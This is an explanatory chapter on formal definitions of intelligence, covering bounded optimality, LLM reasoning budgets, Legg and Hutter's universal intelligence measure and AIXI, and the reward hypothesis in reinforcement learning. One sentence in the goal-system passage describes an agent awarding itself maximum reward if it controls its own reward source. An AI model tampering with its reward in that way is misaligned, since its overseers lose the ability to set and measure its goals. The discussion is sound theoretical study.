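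Combining procedures is useful when the deadline is unknown. Suppose waiting does not lower the score of the taxi on the slower machine, but a traffic warden will move the taxi on at some point in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. If it has no route by then, it scores zero. Medium alone has a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56. If the machine runs Quick first and then Medium, it has Quick's route from second 1 to second 4 and Medium's after that, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.66. Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence for any distribution of deadlines.

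Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads each letter's postcode and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If it has no answer by then, it rejects the letter. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, and assumed that slower networks were more accurate. Both the best sequence of networks and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware, because it had a quick answer ready when the next letter came early. When they made the arrival times more variable, the sequence's performance barely changed.

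This gain is modest and comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve. It is useful mainly because it shows that bounded optimality, unlike perfect rationality, can be a specification for a working design.

Strict bounded optimality can depend on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case results on sufficiently complex problems are at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. One way to build such a program without knowing the deadline is to run the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If the real deadline is t seconds, the first procedure in this series designed for at least t seconds is designed for less than 2t. That procedure and all the shorter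 ones before it take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them all in time.

### Limits of the definition

Someone still has to supply the utility function and the class of environments. If the class contained only one chess opponent, who always played the same moves, the best program might just play a stored winning sequence. That program would be bounded-optimal for the class but useless against any other opponent.

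Finding the best program is also very hard. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and they describe the agents in their proofs as very simple. They show that a system can learn nearly optimal decision procedures from examples, but the learning happens outside the agent. They expect the best designs for harder tasks to be rather arcane.

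Searching for a good program also takes computing time, so the designer must decide how long to search, a version of the problem that made metalevel rationality unworkable. The problem is less serious here because the designer can search before the system goes into use, and the resulting program may make millions of decisions. The definition is useful even if the search stops early, because the designer can still use V to tell which of two programs is better.

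### How long should a language model think?

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. More reasoning often improves the answer, but it costs time and money. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of the subject, describes the goal as choosing the reasoning r for a problem x that maximises

P(r, x) + α × E(r, x)

where P is performance, E is efficiency (not the class of environments) and α sets how much efficiency matters. This is much the same trade-off as in the taxi example, with a reward for efficiency in place of a charge for time.

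Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, connects the topic to bounded optimality and adds the question of when to start computing. In one invented example, a text arrives in four parts over four seconds, and the answer to a question about it is due half a second after the text ends. If the question comes first, a program can count the relevant facts as they arrive, using 1.25 seconds of computing. If the question comes last, that method produces an answer at 5.25 seconds, which is too late. A program that indexes everything before the question arrives meets the deadline but uses 3.25 seconds of computing. The better program therefore depends on whether the question comes before or after the text, even when both are the same.

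Current models can be poor at dividing their reasoning among questions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value on each question and a single limit on total reasoning. A good strategy is to favour questions that earn many points for little work. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, almost regardless of their point values. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models made a serious attempt at only 40 per cent of the questions, and every model scored lower than when the researchers divided the same total equally and set each question separately. Part of this gap may arise because separate questions cannot distract from one another. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't direct it to the valuable questions.

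Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Their models had to work out which two of several variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but tended to switch to eliminating many pairs at once when there were more. Nobody had rewarded them for saving computation, so Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that efficient use of resources emerges by itself.

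The two results are compatible, because choosing a method for one problem is different from deciding which problems to spend effort on. But the task in *Are More Tokens Rational?* did not penalize longer reasoning, so a change of method there is only weak evidence that the models weigh the benefits of reasoning against the computation it uses. Both teams tested open-weight models, and the strongest closed models may do better.

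Training can improve how models allocate their reasoning. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and decide whether to attempt it. In mathematics, this raised scores under a tight limit by up to 417 per cent over the best alternative using the same underlying model. This resembles searching for a bounded-optimal program, because the training adjusts the whole model to do well on a class of tasks within a fixed budget, but it cannot guarantee finding the best program.

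Another approach adds an explicit metareasoning step. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that this step improved results for three leading models on four benchmarks in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also found that deciding what to compute takes substantial work on longer runs. This is a long-standing problem with metalevel rationality, although here the benefit of the extra step evidently outweighed the computation it required.

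### What this changes in the agent definition

Bounded optimality applies the word "rational" to a program's design rather than to each of its actions. The taxi running Medium will sometimes take a worse route than Thorough would have found, but Medium is still the right program to install. Russell goes further and argues that rational action makes no sense as a concept for a bounded system. That seems too strong, because someone with a faster computer can often say which chess move would have been better. But Russell is right that "choose the best move" is a useless instruction for a machine that cannot work out which move is best.

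The revised standard still judges a machine by the success of its actions, so it offers no new argument against the view that intelligence is good reasoning, whether or not it leads to action. It does give reasoning a larger role, however. Jordan and Russell suggest that limited computing power may explain most of what makes intelligence interesting to study, since a machine with unlimited power could have a very simple design.

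Bounded optimality also doesn't measure how intelligent a system is. Medium is the best program for the slow machine but scores 0.65 there, while it scores 0.785 on the fast machine, where another program is better. A thermostat might run the best possible program for its chip and still do very little. By the agent definition, the taxi with the faster computer is more capable even when its program isn't the best one for that computer.

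## How do Legg and Hutter turn goal achievement into a measure of intelligence?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure it, they had to decide which environments count, how to score success in each one and how to combine the scores. Their formula gives every agent a single number between 0 and 1, which they call universal intelligence. Unlike bounded optimality, it allows a comparison between any two agents, whatever hardware they run on.

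### From 70 definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter. They found that intelligence usually belongs to an individual dealing with an environment, that it is related to success at some goal, and that it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these features.

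The features recur, but goals are less common than this summary suggests. Only 14 of the other 70 definitions mention a goal, objective, end or purpose. AI researchers wrote 9 of those and psychologists 5, and none comes from the dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups. Roughly twice as many mention adapting, adjusting or an environment. Several describe only thinking, such as the Wordsmyth dictionary's "The capacity to learn, reason, and understand".

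In their main paper, Legg and Hutter openly start from ten definitions that they consider similar in perspective before turning to the rest. They reject the psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because abstract thinking would still need a definition. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter reply that anyone who lacked these abilities would achieve fewer goals, so their definition already includes them. This is a reasonable argument for the agent definition, but not a finding from the survey.

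The mathematics also came before the survey. Legg and Hutter derived their formula from an ordering of agents in Hutter's work on AIXI, an ideal agent he had introduced in 2000. So their emphasis on agency came partly from the definitions they surveyed, especially those by AI researchers, and partly from their own selection. The survey is good evidence that their definition fits much of what experts had written, but weak evidence that experts agreed on it.

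### Building the formula

The formula starts with one agent, which follows a policy π, in one environment, μ. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far. In the game with two fair coins, for example, μ gives an agent that guesses "one head" a 50 per cent chance of a reward.

Which of two agents has earned more total reward can depend on how long they run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 at every step. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. A common solution is to discount later rewards, but with a discount of 5 per cent a step, an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead. Any fixed limit is too short for some task. Legg and Hutter instead admit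 only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, and V, the agent's expected total reward, lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment that meets this condition. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities, so it can still involve chance. For example, a short program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can predict a series of tosses. Legg and Hutter argue that this class is wide enough for practical purposes because no known law of physics falls outside it.

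There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. People who set IQ tests mark 10 as the correct answer, so they treat a preference for simple patterns as a sign of intelligence.

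Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. No program much shorter than the string itself can print a typical random string of that length. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 11 bits has 1/2,048.

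The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is its expected total reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward is at most 1. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ can't exceed 1.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by how simple it is to describe, not by how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment therefore gets a small weight even if it is easy, for example because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

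Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even obvious patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic learning program, which records how much reward each action brings after each observation, scores higher than both. But it fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down", because it does not remember its last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds there.

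Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives a much larger one, but only on the next step. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom unless it climbs by chance, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. These rankings agree with common sense, although Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and say that more complex agents are usually hard to compare. They don't know how high a person would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score as high or higher, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

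### The agent with the highest score

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each a starting probability based on 2^(−K). After each percept, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the percept likely and lowers the others. Suppose two hypotheses have complexities of 2 and 4 bits, so the simpler one starts out four times as probable. AIXI then receives a percept with a 10 per cent chance under the simpler hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under the other. The new weights are 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.05, so the more complex hypothesis is now twice as probable.

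AIXI then considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries an unfamiliar action whenever the expected benefit of what it would learn exceeds the reward it gives up.

This is the same rule as in the decision about the CT scan, with reward in place of utility and simplicity in place of medical statistics. Universal intelligence averages over the same environments with the same weights, so AIXI gets the highest possible score. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. Deep Blue would presumably beat a newly started AIXI that had not yet learned the rules of chess. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so one should compare it with the method for training a language model. To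 compare it with a finished model, one would first need to give AIXI the same training data.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length, because the new machine can run the old programs through a translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when the shortest program for a string is a trillion bits long. They matter much more for universal intelligence, which gives the most weight to environments with short programs and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit.

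Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B of 4. On another, the two complexities are swapped.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score when A is simpler | Score when B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.0625 × 0.9 = 0.156 | 0.0625 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = **0.25** |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 0.2 = **0.163** | 0.0625 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.09 |

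Agent 2 scores slightly higher than the other agent on the first machine and much lower on the second. A difference of two bits reverses the ranking, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and suggested limiting its complexity. They also described their measure as free of subjective criteria.

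Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice can matter. A universal prior gives every computable environment some positive weight. For any policy that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing, they construct a universal prior that they call dogmatic. It puts a very large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after a single deviation. An AIXI agent with this prior will stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

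The results can be absurd. Suppose the task is to predict a series of bits, with a point for each correct answer, and the dogmatic policy gets one bit in three right. AIXI follows it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. (If AIXI cared only about its next reward, the threat would have no effect and it would predict well.)

Leike and Hutter prove that every computable policy scores close to the maximum under some universal prior, so an agent that does nothing can count as almost maximally intelligent. They also prove that an AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum when a different prior is used to weight the score. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is "a relative theory".

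A weaker defence of AIXI was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because wherever two policies first choose different actions, there is a computable environment that gives the maximum reward for one choice and none for the other.

Leike and Hutter agree that such contrived priors are unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine that would exclude them. An earlier attempt weighted machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but the weights never converge. Another option is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard.

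This seriously weakens the claim that the formula is a neutral measure. Someone has to decide which environments matter most, just as someone had to choose the performance measure for the cleaning robot. The problem is less serious for the informal definition, because under most sensible weights, an agent that does well in nearly all the environments people care about will still score higher than one that does nothing.

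One can also doubt that simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter grant that the simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives it. They want a measure that rewards using Occam's razor on average. Their weights guarantee this, so a high score is not evidence that the real world favours simple hypotheses to the same degree.

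### A score that nobody can calculate

Universal intelligence is also uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. AIXI has the same problem, and its planning would be infeasible even if the length of each environment's shortest program were known.

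Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, which nobody can fully check, and then test real sequences for many particular regularities. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. The analogy is a good defence of the definition, but a measure of intelligence is of little use to engineers unless some workable test gives similar rankings.

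Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, and use that program as an environment. Each additional bit makes a program half as likely to come up, so the sampling itself applies the weights, without K being calculated. The agent's score, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over all the sampled programs.

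Legg and Veness used a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They chose it because every program in it is valid, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. Some programs never stop, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in one cycle. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

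They tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and sampling possible futures.

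In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores rose in the order listed, as Legg and Veness had expected. All the learning agents did worse in shorter episodes, and MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it was allowed to sample more futures. Letting it learn a larger model helped only up to a point, though the margins of error leave some doubt.

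The order of the other agents stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the episode length, and the results were similar when they changed the number of symbols BF could use. This is encouraging, but these are small variations on a single reference machine, which Legg and Veness call one data point. MC-AIXI unsurprisingly scored highest in the long episodes, since it approximates the agent that defines the top of the scale.

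No people took this test, but a rival prototype by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with programs in small environments with three, six or nine states. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) found that Q-learning's performance fell as the environments became more complex, as it should in a good test. But Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than simple Q-learning, and suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited an algorithm better than a person. Most people would blame the choice of environments for this result rather than conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a human being. Whether a test is good therefore still depends on human judgement about which tasks matter.

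### Goals that arrive as rewards

Universal intelligence assumes that an agent receives its goal as a series of numbers, called rewards. Legg and Hutter considered two alternatives, but building the goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and many machines. Rewards work for these dogs and machines too, much as treats do in animal training, and the examiner can give them for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning concerns whether a single number can express every goal.

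One objection to Legg and Hutter's model is that rewards do not come from the environment. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They make the goal system part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple. Like Russell and Norvig's performance measure, the goal system has to stay outside the agent's control. Otherwise the agent could award itself the maximum reward, which Legg and Hutter compare to a person taking drugs.

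This arrangement suits an examination, where the examiner sets the task, but it fits ordinary life less well, because people have to work out what to aim for. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition takes the agent, its boundary with the environment and its goals as given. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with forming the problems to be solved. Rewarding every possible goal would not help, because any action that serves some goals defeats others.

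Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that their measure gives credit for choosing intermediate goals well, since a scientist who is rewarded for discoveries has to find promising problems. But it gives no credit for forming the ultimate goal. Weinbaum and Veitas want to include how an agent forms that goal and how it becomes distinct from its surroundings. They concede, however, that their broader concept can never be stated clearly, so it is hard to see how anyone could use it to compare two systems.

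### Recent revisions

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI. Chen judges six candidates by whether they are close to ordinary usage, exact, scientifically fruitful and simple, criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Reward maximisation does very well on simplicity but has trouble with ordinary usage and testing.

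Some of Chen's objections don't apply to Legg and Hutter's version. Chen argues that counting rewards at every step favours greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. Universal intelligence counts the total reward, so a child who waits for more scores higher. Chen adds that if only the final result counts, a lucky choice looks the same as foresight. That is true of a single trial, but luck is unlikely to produce a high average over many environments.

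Chen also considers success across environments too broad a definition of intelligence, because tardigrades survive extreme cold and pressure and some viruses infect many species. This is a better argument against defining intelligence as biological adaptation than against Legg and Hutter's measure, since a tardigrade would presumably do badly at the coin game and most other tasks in their sum.

The objection about motivation is harder to answer. A program that plays a puzzle game pursues the score, but a person may care more about enjoying the game, so a lower human score could reflect a different goal rather than less ability. Legg and Hutter's formula relies on every agent pursuing the reward, which is easy to arrange for a program but not for a person.

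Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Although this definition puts prediction first, benefiting still seems to require a goal, because something has to count as a benefit.

Other revisions keep the formula and make it easier to use. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks:

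I(π) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(π)

Here Pᵢ is the agent's performance on task i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is a weight for the task's difficulty. Anyone with the list and the weights can calculate this score. They make explicit the choice that Legg and Hutter left to the reference machine, and two laboratories with different lists may rank the same agents differently.

AIXI also cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI, or one in which it is part of the environment, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues report that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses both problems by extending the theory to environments that can contain other universal agents.

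Hutter and Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper shows how they use the measure now. It describes a scale that runs from a typical human, through systems that outperform large groups of experts, up to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and nobody has calculated it for a person or a language model. The measure gives them a reason to treat intelligence as a continuous quantity that can rise far above the human level.

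Legg and Hutter also recognise that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in this one. One could restrict the measure to tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A milder option is to give such tasks more weight, which amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

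Genewein and colleagues write that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, but they see a resemblance between AIXI and current systems. Training a large model to predict text from the internet can be viewed as a limited version of AIXI's method of prediction. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning and decision-making to turn such a predictor into a general agent. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely today's agent systems follow this design.

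## What does reinforcement learning assume about intelligence?

Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, whereas reinforcement learning usually studies one at a time and describes it simply enough to make the calculations practical. This description assumes that a number, called the reward, can measure progress towards a goal and that the agent should maximise the total. Richard Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, has proposed that every goal can be described this way. Sutton and three colleagues later argued that maximising reward is also enough to produce intelligence.

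### Markov decision processes

The usual description of an environment is a Markov decision process. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, build theirs from a starting state and five other parts:

- S is the set of states that the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- T gives the transitions, so T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
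- R is the reward, here written R(s, a).
- γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The return is the discounted total of all rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from starting there and following a given policy. If the policy chooses action a in state s, then

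V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The value today is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent will be tomorrow.

Suppose an agent decides each day whether a hospital should use its scanner or have it serviced. The scanner is either sound or worn. (The numbers are made up.)

| State | Action | Reward | State the next day |
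|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Use | 10 | Sound or worn, 50 per cent each |
| Sound | Service | 0 | Sound |
| Worn | Use | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Sound |

Let γ be 0.9. One policy is to use the scanner every day. Once worn, it earns 4 a day for ever, so V(worn) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. For a sound scanner,

V(sound) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(sound) + 0.5 × 40) = 28 + 0.45 × V(sound)

which gives V(sound) = 50.9.

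Another policy is to use the scanner while it is sound and service it when it is worn. Now V(worn) = 0.9 × V(sound), and

V(sound) = 10 + 0.45 × V(sound) + 0.45 × 0.9 × V(sound)

so V(sound) = 69.0 and V(worn) = 62.1. Both are higher than before. To see that no other policy does better, try changing one day's action. Using a worn scanner for one more day before servicing it gives 4 + 0.9 × 62.1 = 59.9, which is less than 62.1. Servicing a sound one gives 0.9 × 69.0 = 62.1, which is less than 69.0. In a Markov decision process, a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.

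The best policy depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.5 the two policies tie, both giving state values of 16 and 8, and below that the agent should run the worn scanner forever. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, and somebody has to choose it along with the rewards.

In this example the agent knows the whole table. Reinforcement learning is for cases where it doesn't and has to learn the transitions and rewards by trial and error. Often the agent can't observe the state either. For example, a diagnostic system has to infer the disease from test results. For such cases researchers use a partially observable version of the process, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.

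### The reward hypothesis

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward.

The reward hypothesis matters for AI because of Sutton's definition of intelligence, which he took from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" presumably excludes things like muscle strength, which also help an animal get what it wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has also built AI.

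McCarthy's definition leaves open what it takes to have a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, reports that Sutton answered with Dennett's test of usefulness, so whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on the observer. This does not quite fit the mathematics. A designer put the scanner agent's reward in the table, but nobody wrote one down for a squirrel, so saying that a squirrel maximises a reward is a description of its behaviour that may be more or less useful.

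Researchers also use "goal" in a more everyday sense, to mean a definite accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) criticises the reward-based definition as limiting for this reason.

### Which goals can a reward express?

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can rank policies in the same order as those preferences. They prove that it can if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

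- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
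- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by the discount for that step, and has no other effect on it.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. They guarantee that every history has a utility, and one could define each reward as the change in utility that a step brings. But calculating that reward might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. With the fifth axiom, utility breaks down one step at a time:

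u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and the discount may differ from step to step. The textbook's rational agent maximises expected utility, so its preferences satisfy four of the five axioms, and anyone who accepts that account of rationality can dispute only the fifth.

Abel and colleagues had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one of them, the agent has two states and two actions and must choose a different action in each state. For example, a patient who has an injection every morning and evening might need to avoid using the same arm twice in a day. The two acceptable policies are to use the left arm in the morning and the right in the evening, or the reverse. No Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal and the other two worse.

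Suppose the two acceptable policies, left-then-right and right-then-left, are both optimal. Then either arm is an optimal choice in the morning, and either is optimal in the evening. In a Markov decision process, the value of an evening choice doesn't depend on what the patient did in the morning, so any combination of optimal choices is an optimal policy. Left-then-left and right-then-right are therefore optimal too, although they break the rule.

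Adding up the rewards for one day shows the same thing. Write m for a morning reward and e for an evening one, with L and R for the arms:

- Acceptable days: (m_L + γe_R) + (m_R + γe_L)
- Unacceptable days: (m_L + γe_L) + (m_R + γe_R)

The two totals are equal whatever the numbers are, so the acceptable days cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the transitions doesn't help.

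The task breaks the fifth axiom because in the evening the patient prefers whichever arm was not injected that morning. The axiom allows the morning's choice to weaken the preference between evening options but not to reverse it. Recording the morning's arm in the state solves the problem. "Evening after left" and "evening after right" become separate states, and a reward of 1 for switching arms is enough to express the goal. Remembering one injection adds few states, but a goal that depends on a long history can require far more, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

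Abel and colleagues found such tasks under nearly every condition they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Some tasks can be expressed in each of two environments separately, but no single reward works in both.

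Extra memory doesn't help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can do so when it requires an agent to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise its income while keeping its average energy balance at or above zero. Plan A earns 1 and has an energy balance of 0. Plan B earns 5 but has a balance of -2, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and has a balance of 4. If the firm tosses a coin between A and C, it earns 0.5 on average. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it earns 2.5 on average with an average balance of 1, so it prefers the gamble that includes B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. The firm could put a price on energy instead, but that would be a different goal.

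Completeness also excludes some familiar attitudes. A person may be unable to compare justice with mercy, which is different from finding them equally good.

Some researchers conclude that the reward hypothesis is wrong. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, tasks that require avoiding risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers the same three classes and gives conditions for telling when a reward will work. Bowling and colleagues agree that risk causes trouble, but they trace their own example to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding to the state. These researchers disagree less than the titles suggest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that whether the hypothesis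 is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. The hypothesis does not hold for everything that people call a goal, but it is true, or very nearly, of the goals that a textbook rational agent can have, provided that the state includes enough memory.

A reward may exist even if no one can write it down. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

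### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes the much bolder thesis that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. The reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal, whereas this thesis is about what an agent needs to pursue even one goal well. Even if no reward captures justice, an agent that maximised something much simpler might still have to see, plan and talk.

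The main example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To do well, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember where they are and bluff other squirrels about where it hid them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory or social intelligence, because reducing hunger in a complicated world requires all of them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need language to predict messes from conversation, and some social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

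Silver and colleagues think that treating abilities as ways to maximize reward explains more than studying each ability separately. It accounts for why an animal can tell crocodiles from logs and how its abilities fit together. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Earlier researchers studying the game of Go had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them all together, with only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

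On this view, the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble might begin by learning to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting company. General intelligence would then come from a single reward in one sufficiently rich environment, whereas Legg and Hutter average over many environments.

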